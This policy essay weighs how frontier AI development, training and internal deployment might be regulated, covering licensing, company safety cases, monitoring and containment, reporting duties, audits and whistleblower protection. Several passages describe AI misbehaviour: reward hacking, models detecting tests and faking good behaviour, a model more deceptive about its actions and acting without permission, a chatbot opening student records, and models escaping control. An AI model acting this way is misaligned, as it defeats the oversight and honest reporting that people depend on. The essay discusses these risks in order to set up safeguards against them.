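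A ban on recursive self-improvement would also raise a practical problem of definition. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026), a data scientist whose default is to apply existing laws sector by sector, asks whether it would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear definition, the ban might accidentally outlaw ordinary research. Libertarians object on principle. The Advocates liken a licence for development to prior restraint, the legal term for government stopping speech before publication, though it is unsettled whether American courts would treat training a model as speech.

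The best reply is that a regulator can judge how a company runs an experiment without predicting its result. For example, it can require that a training environment have no live internet connection without knowing what the model will be able to do. Lorica accepts this. He calls training security the least controversial proposal on his list, and he would require companies to watch for unauthorised activity by agents and report serious incidents involving internal models. He finds short delays to finish safety testing reasonable. He is also open in principle to requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one, though he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

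Fryer's argument can support the same conclusion, because he wants rules that reveal hidden information, and a duty to disclose test results does that better than waiting for release. A commenter on Hanson's post raised a related objection, that companies in less of a hurry would make fewer careless mistakes with the methods they have, even without brilliant new insights into control.

The uncertainty also shrinks as development proceeds. Before pretraining, an official would have little more than the size of the run and the record of earlier models. By the time of internal deployment, the company has transcripts from reinforcement learning and results from internal testing. The argument is therefore strong against requiring a licence to begin pretraining, but weak against requiring a check before staff start using the finished model.

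### Who can afford to comply

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and test teams over billions of dollars in revenue, but small competitors can't. Townhall warns that new federal rules could create an oligopoly of the companies that already dominate AI and crush the open-source developers who compete with them. This suspicion is stronger because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves ask for regulation.

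Approval could be expensive. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said in October 2026 that getting a new drug approved takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI deserves at least a similar test, according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*. If a model needed that much work, approval would cost about as much as the frontier training run itself, based on AI Frontiers' 2025 estimate. A billion dollars is also twice the annual revenue at which California's SB 53 begins to treat a developer as large. Testing a model would probably cost far less than clinical trials, but no one has estimated the cost of a full regime.

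The usual reply is to exempt developers that don't train frontier models. Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks and leave out startups and academic work below that level. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its requirements. Companies that can afford to train a frontier model can probably also afford to evaluate it.

Hanson doubts that such a boundary would hold. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year (range: threefold to thirtyfold). At the tenfold rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost $100 in two years. At the ends of his range, it would cost about $1,100 or $11. As prices fell, more people could afford a system of any given power, so a rule tied to that power would cover more people every year.

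Moving the threshold up with the frontier solves this only if the frontier keeps moving. Hanson argues that if regulation held back the leaders, others would catch up and the regulator would have to cover them too. Rules at release have an advantage here because they let the leaders keep developing. However, his figures concern the cost of answers, and the cost of training a frontier model need not fall with it.

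The cost argument also divides the two camps. A company that keeps its models closed can earn something from them without releasing them, by using them to write code and do research. An open-source developer has to release, and can't take back a model's parameters once people have downloaded them. A demanding test at release would therefore fall hardest on the developers the argument is meant to protect. Concern for small competitors supports relying on existing law or setting a high threshold, but it gives little reason to regulate release and leave training alone.

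### Power over research

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that LeCun compared the action against Anthropic to banning the printing press. Separately, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a federal court in California has granted the company a preliminary injunction in that dispute.

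Opponents of development-stage controls see these episodes as a warning. Officials used powers that Congress had created for other purposes, and a standing power to halt research would make such actions easier. AI as Normal Technology warns that a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to restrict open models, then license releases, and might end up controlling which research people can share. The essay calls for supporters of strong measures to specify where they would stop. Hanson sees a real risk that an AI agency would expand its scope to most software and hardware, because agencies tend to grow and no clear line separates AI from other programs.

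The opposite danger is capture, where the industry controls its regulator. The leading AI companies would fund Hassabis's standards body, though he would balance this by including independent experts and open-source representatives on its board, according to Fortune (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart are sceptical of this approach. They argue that FINRA works as well as it does because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under a public agency. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. Ramzanali and Lenhart also describe a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers. It would have overridden state disclosure laws, let companies pay their own evaluators, and set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

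Ramzanali and Lenhart draw a different lesson from the same events. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call the June actions "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute. On this view, the remedy for arbitrary power is a law that defines when officials may act and an expert agency to apply it. The injunction suggests that courts can restrain the executive, although a preliminary ruling doesn't decide the case.

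This reply is convincing up to a point. The June restrictions applied to access and release, so they show that officials can abuse power at the stage where supporters of pre-release testing want them to have it. Capture is no less likely there, since the same companies would be lobbying and paying. But abuse may be harder to detect during research, which favours leaving research alone. When the government cuts off a released model, customers notice at once and journalists ask why. An order to stop an unannounced experiment might stay secret, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill might not complain. Any law that allowed such orders would need to require their publication and quick court review.

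### The comparison with medicines

The Observer essay relies on an analogy with drugs. Laboratories around the world freely develop compounds, including dangerous ones, and a well-defined barrier separates that work from the pharmacy. The author wants the same barrier for AI.

In an interview published in the Guardian on 3 November 2026, Hinton also asked for something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model "does more good than harm before it is released". He cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as proof that releasing a product and suing later is the wrong method. *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, in Tom's Guide, quotes the interview.

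His proposal concerns evidence before marketing, but that does not make him an opponent of earlier controls. He has called approval before release "the very least" that AI needs, and he told CNN that it would be foolish to keep developing these systems before people understand how to live with them. He explains the urgency in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, saying that if AI takes over, "you don’t get a second chance".

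The analogy leaves out a step. American law requires permission before a company sells a new drug, and it also requires permission before anyone tests that drug in people. The procedure takes its name from the application, the investigational new drug application, or IND. It works as follows:

1. A company discovers a compound and studies it in cells and animals. It needs no permission from the FDA to begin this work, although safety studies that it later submits must meet quality standards.
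2. Before the first human dose, the company files an IND. It contains the animal results, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial: who will receive it, at what dose and under which doctors.
3. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it does not, the trial may begin. If it finds an unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge the risk, it can impose a "clinical hold".
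4. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and participants must generally give informed consent.
5. Trials usually grow in stages, from a few dozen people to hundreds and often thousands. The company must report serious, unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. The FDA can halt a trial already under way.
6. Only after this does the company apply for permission to sell.

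The history of thalidomide makes the omission worse. The FDA had not approved the drug for sale in the United States when its dangers became known, but the American company that hoped to market it had already given it to more than a thousand doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients as an experimental product. The law did not then require the company to notify the FDA before such tests. Congress strengthened the law in 1962, and the modern IND procedure followed. The United States therefore began to control the testing of drugs in people partly because an unreleased drug had done harm.

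The comparison's implications for AI depend on which step corresponds to the first human dose. Pretraining on isolated machines looks like work in cells and animals, and here the analogy supports the defenders of free research. Letting an agent act on a live network, or giving staff a new model with access to company systems, looks more like a trial, because people outside the experiment can get hurt. It is worse than a trial in one respect, because patients agree to take part and Hugging Face did not. California's vetoed SB 1047 came close to requiring the equivalent of an IND. It would have required an assessment before a company used a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, but it would have let risky evaluations go ahead without one.

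Defenders of regulating only release and use can fairly object that most internal use is harmless. An engineer who asks an isolated model to summarise a document takes far less risk than someone who swallows an untested drug. A sensible rule would depend on what the model can do and what it is connected to, and would leave much everyday work unregulated.

The analogy has limits for every side. A drug trial measures the effect of a fixed substance on a particular medical condition. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its developer can give it new tools after release, so a favourable result covers only the uses and conditions that the evaluators examined, as Libnanews observes. It is unclear what would count as statistical evidence of "more good than harm". The IND procedure requires only a plan, the early evidence, and a reason to think the next step is acceptably safe. It would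 be easier to adapt to AI than the other approval that drugs need, and it comes before release.

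## The case for leaving training and testing to the companies' own rules

AI companies already run their own checks between stages of development, and some people would rely on those checks alone. They accept that training and testing need rules, unlike those who would regulate only release and use, but they would let each company write its own rules and decide when to change them.

### Knowledge, speed and example

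The people who train a model usually know far more about how it can go wrong than an official could. In reinforcement learning, a model may get a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task without solving it, which engineers call reward hacking, and training then strengthens the habit. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If the automated grader can read the model's written reasoning, training may teach the model to write whatever scores well, and the reasoning stops being good evidence of what the model is doing. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hides the reasoning from the grader to avoid this. Few legislators would have known to require that, and a change in training methods could make the rule useless within a year.

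Companies can also change their rules in days. By 19 August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Help Net Security had reported many changes at OpenAI. The company had stopped research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then let individual workloads resume after assessing each one. It gave staff 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was a false alarm, and expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't. After deciding on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. By contrast, the audit requirement that Illinois enacted that summer doesn't take effect until 2028.

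But a company that can tighten a rule in a week can relax it just as quickly, without anyone else's consent. OpenAI made these changes only after the break-in. That August the company admitted that its safety rulebook was out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Good practices may also spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to match them, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that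 after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has seen customers and the media exert similar pressure.

He admits that the strategy contains a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

The recruiting story is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he calls the practice only "X". Embedded evaluators are an example that outsiders can check. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September and that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. No law required any of this, and OpenAI went from promise to signed agreements in about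 nine weeks. But thezvi thinks OpenAI's version falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Leading by example has this weakness in general, because a competitor can copy the name of a practice and weaken its content. The pressure also works best on things that recruits and journalists can see, and they can't see how carefully a company reviews its training data.

Amodei, the best-known advocate of raising standards by example, now wants the law to back those standards up. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real". His essay outlines legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this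 programme voluntarily.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The most detailed company rules for training are in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI believes that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, before it continues any frontier RL run. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match those industries' rigour, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect internally when it published them.

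The team that wants to train the model writes the case, which must cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training.** The team explains how it has reduced the chance that training itself will teach bad behaviour. People and AI agents review the data and repair flawed tasks, and the team measures how often the model recognises that it is in a test.
- **Containment.** The team shows that several layers of security surround both the model's working environment and the research systems beneath it. OpenAI keeps attacking these layers to find gaps. It also stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them later.
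- **Monitoring.** The team shows that its monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and sets a time limit for responding to urgent alerts.

The case should also address the remaining risk. thezvi thinks the full list would be "miles ahead" of current practice but worries that it works by listing risks. Such a list will miss any danger its writers haven't thought of.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. This makes criticism somebody's job, which is useful in a company where most people want the run to start, but it works only if the reviewer feels free to be blunt.

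That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it dismissed the three for breaking its policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute this. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs will write weaker dissents.

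The safety case next goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run, which is stricter than a rule under which the head of safety only gives advice. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power. OpenAI also makes the leaders in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and counts this in their performance reviews.

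Once the run is under way, urgent alerts go to a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert within the time limit. Automatic stops can fail, though. On 20 September, someone responded to an alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff halted it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). A pause triggered only by an unanswered alert might not have helped, because somebody had answered.

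A safety case can also fail because circumstances change. If staff discover something that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately activate a plan to pause every run that depends on that safety case. Internal oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, have access to the safety cases, and auditors must get enough access to test whether the arguments hold.

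After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, for example removing one part of the training and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Employees receive regular updates and can ask for the original records. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible, and when the investigation ends it publishes its conclusions and the changes it will make.

卜 describes this disclosure as a requirement, but OpenAI tells the public only after its investigation, and it decides when the investigation is over. The state laws set fixed deadlines for reporting, but a company's own rule can cover many more events than the laws' narrow definitions. thezvi would go further and count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model stopped before succeeding.

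### Reviews between stages

The September guidelines stop at RL. For later stages, OpenAI relies on the safety reviews it described in November, which take place between research, internal deployment and external deployment.

OpenAI changes its protections as a model advances. During research, it is least certain how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now believes frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Employees can't use a completely isolated model for practical work, so as access widens, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage, the company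 assesses whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and reach.

This approach resembles a drug trial that expands in stages, except that OpenAI also acts as the FDA. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. The word "may" gives OpenAI considerable discretion over how much scrutiny each decision gets.

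These reviews can stop a model's release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. According to thezvi, Altman told CNBC that this was a normal business decision because the model would not have served users well. In this case, both commercial and safety reasons favored cancelling the release.

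### The companies' general frameworks

The specific procedures fall under broader policies for catastrophic risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three of these policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In all three, the company tested for dangerous abilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment, and committed to halting development or deployment if its safeguards were too weak for the risk. The policies have since diverged.

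The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models at the "High" level and safeguards during development for models at the higher "Critical" level. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board committee oversees the process. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI (2026) noted in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

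The framework that California can enforce under SB 53 is most likely the narrower one. OpenAI would then face no legal penalty for breaking its stricter rules for training, unless it also wrote them into that framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a firmer promise. Under the 2025 version, once a model reached a certain level of ability in AI research, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, describes these requirements.

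Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying. Calvin objects that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. He adds that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, including the delay of Mythos and very aggressive filtering of biological content. These show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but they don't replace a rule for when it must. METR has questioned the methodology of one of the company's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low.

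Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert thresholds", levels of test performance that suggest a model may be approaching a dangerous ability. In the version quoted in the LessWrong comparison, reaching a threshold leads to a response plan, which company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council must review and approve. The company already carried out safety-case reviews before external launches, and in September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. This trigger is more specific than OpenAI's "in some cases", but employees of the same corporate group give the approval.

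### Joint arrangements

A company may hesitate to bind itself alone, so several have made commitments together. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press reports, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Signing was voluntary, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and promised to appoint someone to oversee it.

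The accord has still had some influence. Amodei cites it as support for embedded evaluators across the industry, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to honour it. The agreements have Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess OpenAI's models and safeguards during training and internal use, and this gives the company's safety cases an outside check. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's agreement gives METR staff "employee-like access", with exceptions such as the design of Anthropic's models.

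The companies' most ambitious joint plan is a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. OpenAI has elsewhere committed to a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support". The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 and plan to run it without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

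| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Another team, internal oversight bodies and auditors | A pause, an internal investigation and consequences in performance reviews |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | OpenAI, sometimes with its Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI decides |
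| Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Each company | Company bodies, and outsiders whom the company invites | The company decides, unless a law makes the promise enforceable |
| White House accord | Each signatory | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The host company | The evaluators, within agreed limits | Evaluators can publish criticism but cannot stop work |
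| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The founding companies, under current plans | Still undecided | Still undecided |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and that the authority, like the one in Hassabis's plan, is modeled on FINRA. Most brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The companies' authority would have no law behind it, so a developer could decline to join, or leave when a standard became expensive.

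Antitrust law also limits the plan. Rivals can share methods for testing models fairly safely, but an agreement to delay their products might look like a cartel. thezvi wanted Anthropic to hold back its next large models while OpenAI was being cautious, but he did not ask for a public commitment because of the legal concerns. He also argues that the antitrust problem disappears when companies act in response to a law or a lawsuit. If he is right, companies can agree on how to test a model but may need legislation before agreeing to slow down.

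## The case for compulsory reporting and outside inspection during development

A company that writes its own safety rules usually also decides how much outsiders learn about whether it followed them. Supporters of compulsory reporting want this set by law. Companies would have to tell a public body how they train, test and use their models, and let outsiders check what they report, but they would not need anyone's permission to go ahead.

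### Who should see inside, and why

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, is an early statement of this view. It argues that safety tests before sale suit cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its parameters, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims that nobody intended and sabotage research. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of this. Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can end the risk of internal misuse by ending internal use, but a trained model's parameters remain worth stealing even when the model is not running.

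METR wants companies to test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to publish how they will decide whether to train larger ones. It also wants independent experts to examine these measures. METR thinks the public deserves to know about the risks companies impose on it, but concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

Apollo Research would send the information to fewer people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* concentrates on two dangers. Models that help build their successors could gradually escape human control, and a small group inside a company could use AI abilities that nobody outside knows about to gain enormous power or even stage a coup. Apollo recommends that each company set up a team and a board to supervise internal deployment, share safety documents with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, and prepare emergency plans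 with governments. The team and board would offer little protection against a coup planned by the people who appoint them, so Apollo's argument depends heavily on the reports to government.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, gives more weight to theft and sabotage. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney argue that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop nation-states from stealing internal models. IAPS therefore favours giving regulators detailed reports and the public much less detail.

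The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute concerned with democracy and civil rights, approaches the subject through Congress. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published after the summer's break-ins, Toh (2026) called on the government to evaluate systemic failures as a basis for regulation. Days later, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) added that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. Unlike confidential reports to an agency, public hearings could inform voters, but they usually come after something has gone wrong.

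### What a company would report

California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies in detail what a company must disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose what a model can do, what staff use it for, what safeguards apply to it, and how the company governs its use.

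Their list covers more models than the usual definition of internal deployment would. It includes any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if the public can use the same model. This seems right, because a company can give a released model access to its training systems, which no customer could do, and releasing the model doesn't remove that risk.

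For companies that find the whole list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the model's abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

In the IAPS guide to risk reports, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues ask companies to provide a safety case, which is an argument as well as a set of facts. It should consider the means, motive and opportunity that the model, or an employee, might have to cause harm. Means are the abilities needed to cause harm without being caught. Evidence about a model's motive includes tests in which it believes nobody is watching, and evidence about opportunity includes its permissions and the quality of the monitoring.

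The argument that the model isn't capable of it becomes less convincing with each new model. The argument that the model wouldn't get the chance is strongest when the company regularly tests its controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

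The report should include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. The company only has to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This standard is practical, but it could loosen over time. If companies release riskier models, the baseline rises and the same internal deployment looks safer by comparison.

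### A report on a model that writes research code

Suppose that on 1 March a company gives 300 researchers a new model that writes and runs code for experiments. The model is much better at this than anything the company sells, and it can work for hours without anyone steering it. The table combines the two proposals. Charnock and colleagues let companies decide, for now, exactly which information to make public and which to keep confidential, so the table is based on their general reasoning, not on a legal requirement.

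| Entry | Public | Confidential, for the regulator or a trusted evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to released models | Whether it is a variant of a released model, after a short delay | The same information immediately |
| Abilities | Areas where it surpasses released models, and scores on public tests of programming and AI research | Full test methods, and the share of tasks in the company's own code that it can complete |
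| Tasks | "Writes and runs research code" | The projects and training systems it works on |
| Independence | No details | How long it works without steering, and which commands it can run |
| Human review | The general method | The share of changes to training code that an expert checks |
| Computing | At most a broad trend | The share of the company's internal model use that goes to this model |
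| Safeguards | The kinds of monitoring in use | How the monitors work, how much known bad behaviour they catch, and weaknesses found in tests |
| Signs of bad behaviour | A summary of tests and incidents | Detailed results and logs |
| Rules for staff | Prohibited uses, and how employees can raise concerns | Details of internal and external audits |
| Access and insider threats | No details | Numbers of people at each level of access, vetting, and security violations |
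| Safety case | The conclusion and main reasons, with redactions | The full argument and the strongest counterarguments |

Information about insider threats would go in a separate confidential annex, because describing how a company catches disloyal employees would help those employees. Delaney and colleagues add that redactions may also be needed because a misbehaving AI system might read the published report. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a company revealed it had moved much of its computing to internal research, competitors might speed up their own internal research.

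Under the IAPS timetable, the company's first report would be due by 15 March, within 14 days of the start of use. If, on 10 April, the company also let the model edit the code that trains its successor, an update would be due by 24 April because the model would have more opportunity to cause harm. Repairing a bug in one of its tools would not require an update. If nothing else changed, the next report would be due by 24 July, three months after the last one.

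Charnock and colleagues propose a similar schedule, every 90 days or whenever use changes significantly, whichever comes first. They would also require a report on any new privileged use, even if the company believed its existing safety case covered the risk. This would give companies less discretion to decide that a change doesn't matter.

Under the IAPS timetable, a regulator would have received a report on Claude Mythos Preview by 10 March 2026, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model. By then, staff could already have been using it for two weeks. Apollo wants companies to share documents before internal use begins. Officials could then ask questions while the answers can still affect the decision to start using the model. But if the company has to wait for those questions, reporting starts to resemble a licence.

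In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a narrower duty, under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would cover the research-code model in the example, but not internal uses unrelated to building new models.

### Incidents and near misses

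Periodic reports describe how a system normally works, while incident reports describe departures from that. The most useful incident reports may be about events that harmed nobody.

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, gives an example from her work as an AI auditor. A university chatbot meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, began opening students' personal records, though it did nothing further with the data. Engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but they made no official record because no rule required one. August learned of it only because the university had chosen to hire her.

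August sees the same gap at a larger scale in the Hugging Face attack. Teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside knew. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. She would require companies to register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a fixed legal deadline. Independent audits would have to cover testing environments as well as released products. She thinks a pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first, and she points out that none of her proposals would require anyone to slow down.

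Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI also considers voluntary reports insufficient. He wants compulsory incident reporting, together with the power to investigate serious cases. Investigation matters because the first report of an accident often contains mistakes, and the company that writes it has an interest in looking good.

A duty to report every near miss could create more paperwork than a small office can handle. A sensible law might require companies to report serious events promptly, such as an agent reaching an outside network, and to summarize the rest as counts and patterns in the quarterly report.

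### Audits and evaluators required by law

Auditors visit at set intervals, whereas an embedded evaluator can notice concerns that are never recorded. Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028, but no American state requires embedded evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Lori Trahan (D) and Jay Obernolte (R), would embed outside evaluators in frontier labs, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). But if the law let companies choose, pay and dismiss their evaluators, the evaluators would have a reason to avoid upsetting them. A public agency could instead license and assign evaluators, and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. The law would also need to say what evaluators may see, whether they can report directly to the government, and what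 the company must do about their findings.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in September that industry could capture a system like this, or that the system could become a "regulatory moat" that keeps out smaller rivals. CDT also noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. An evaluator who watches for cyberattacks may not check whether a company is using its internal model to monitor employees.

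### Protecting employees who report dangers

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, but an AI researcher may be worried about something that no law forbids. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, and also objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns.

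*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the financial pressure to stay silent that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, faced when he left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

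The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act addresses risks that are not yet illegal. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect people who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real. The bill covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, so it might protect some embedded evaluators.

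Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any senator can block, and it was still pending in November. It and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Both bills have Republican sponsors, so they probably stand a better chance than most AI legislation if their supporters reintroduce them.

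### What inspectors can do at nuclear plants and banks

METR compares powerful AI with nuclear technology, whose developers must take strict security measures long before anyone uses it. American nuclear regulation also offers a model for embedded evaluators. Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants, usually at least two per site. They live nearby, walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and read the operator's records of faults. The NRC has traditionally moved them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

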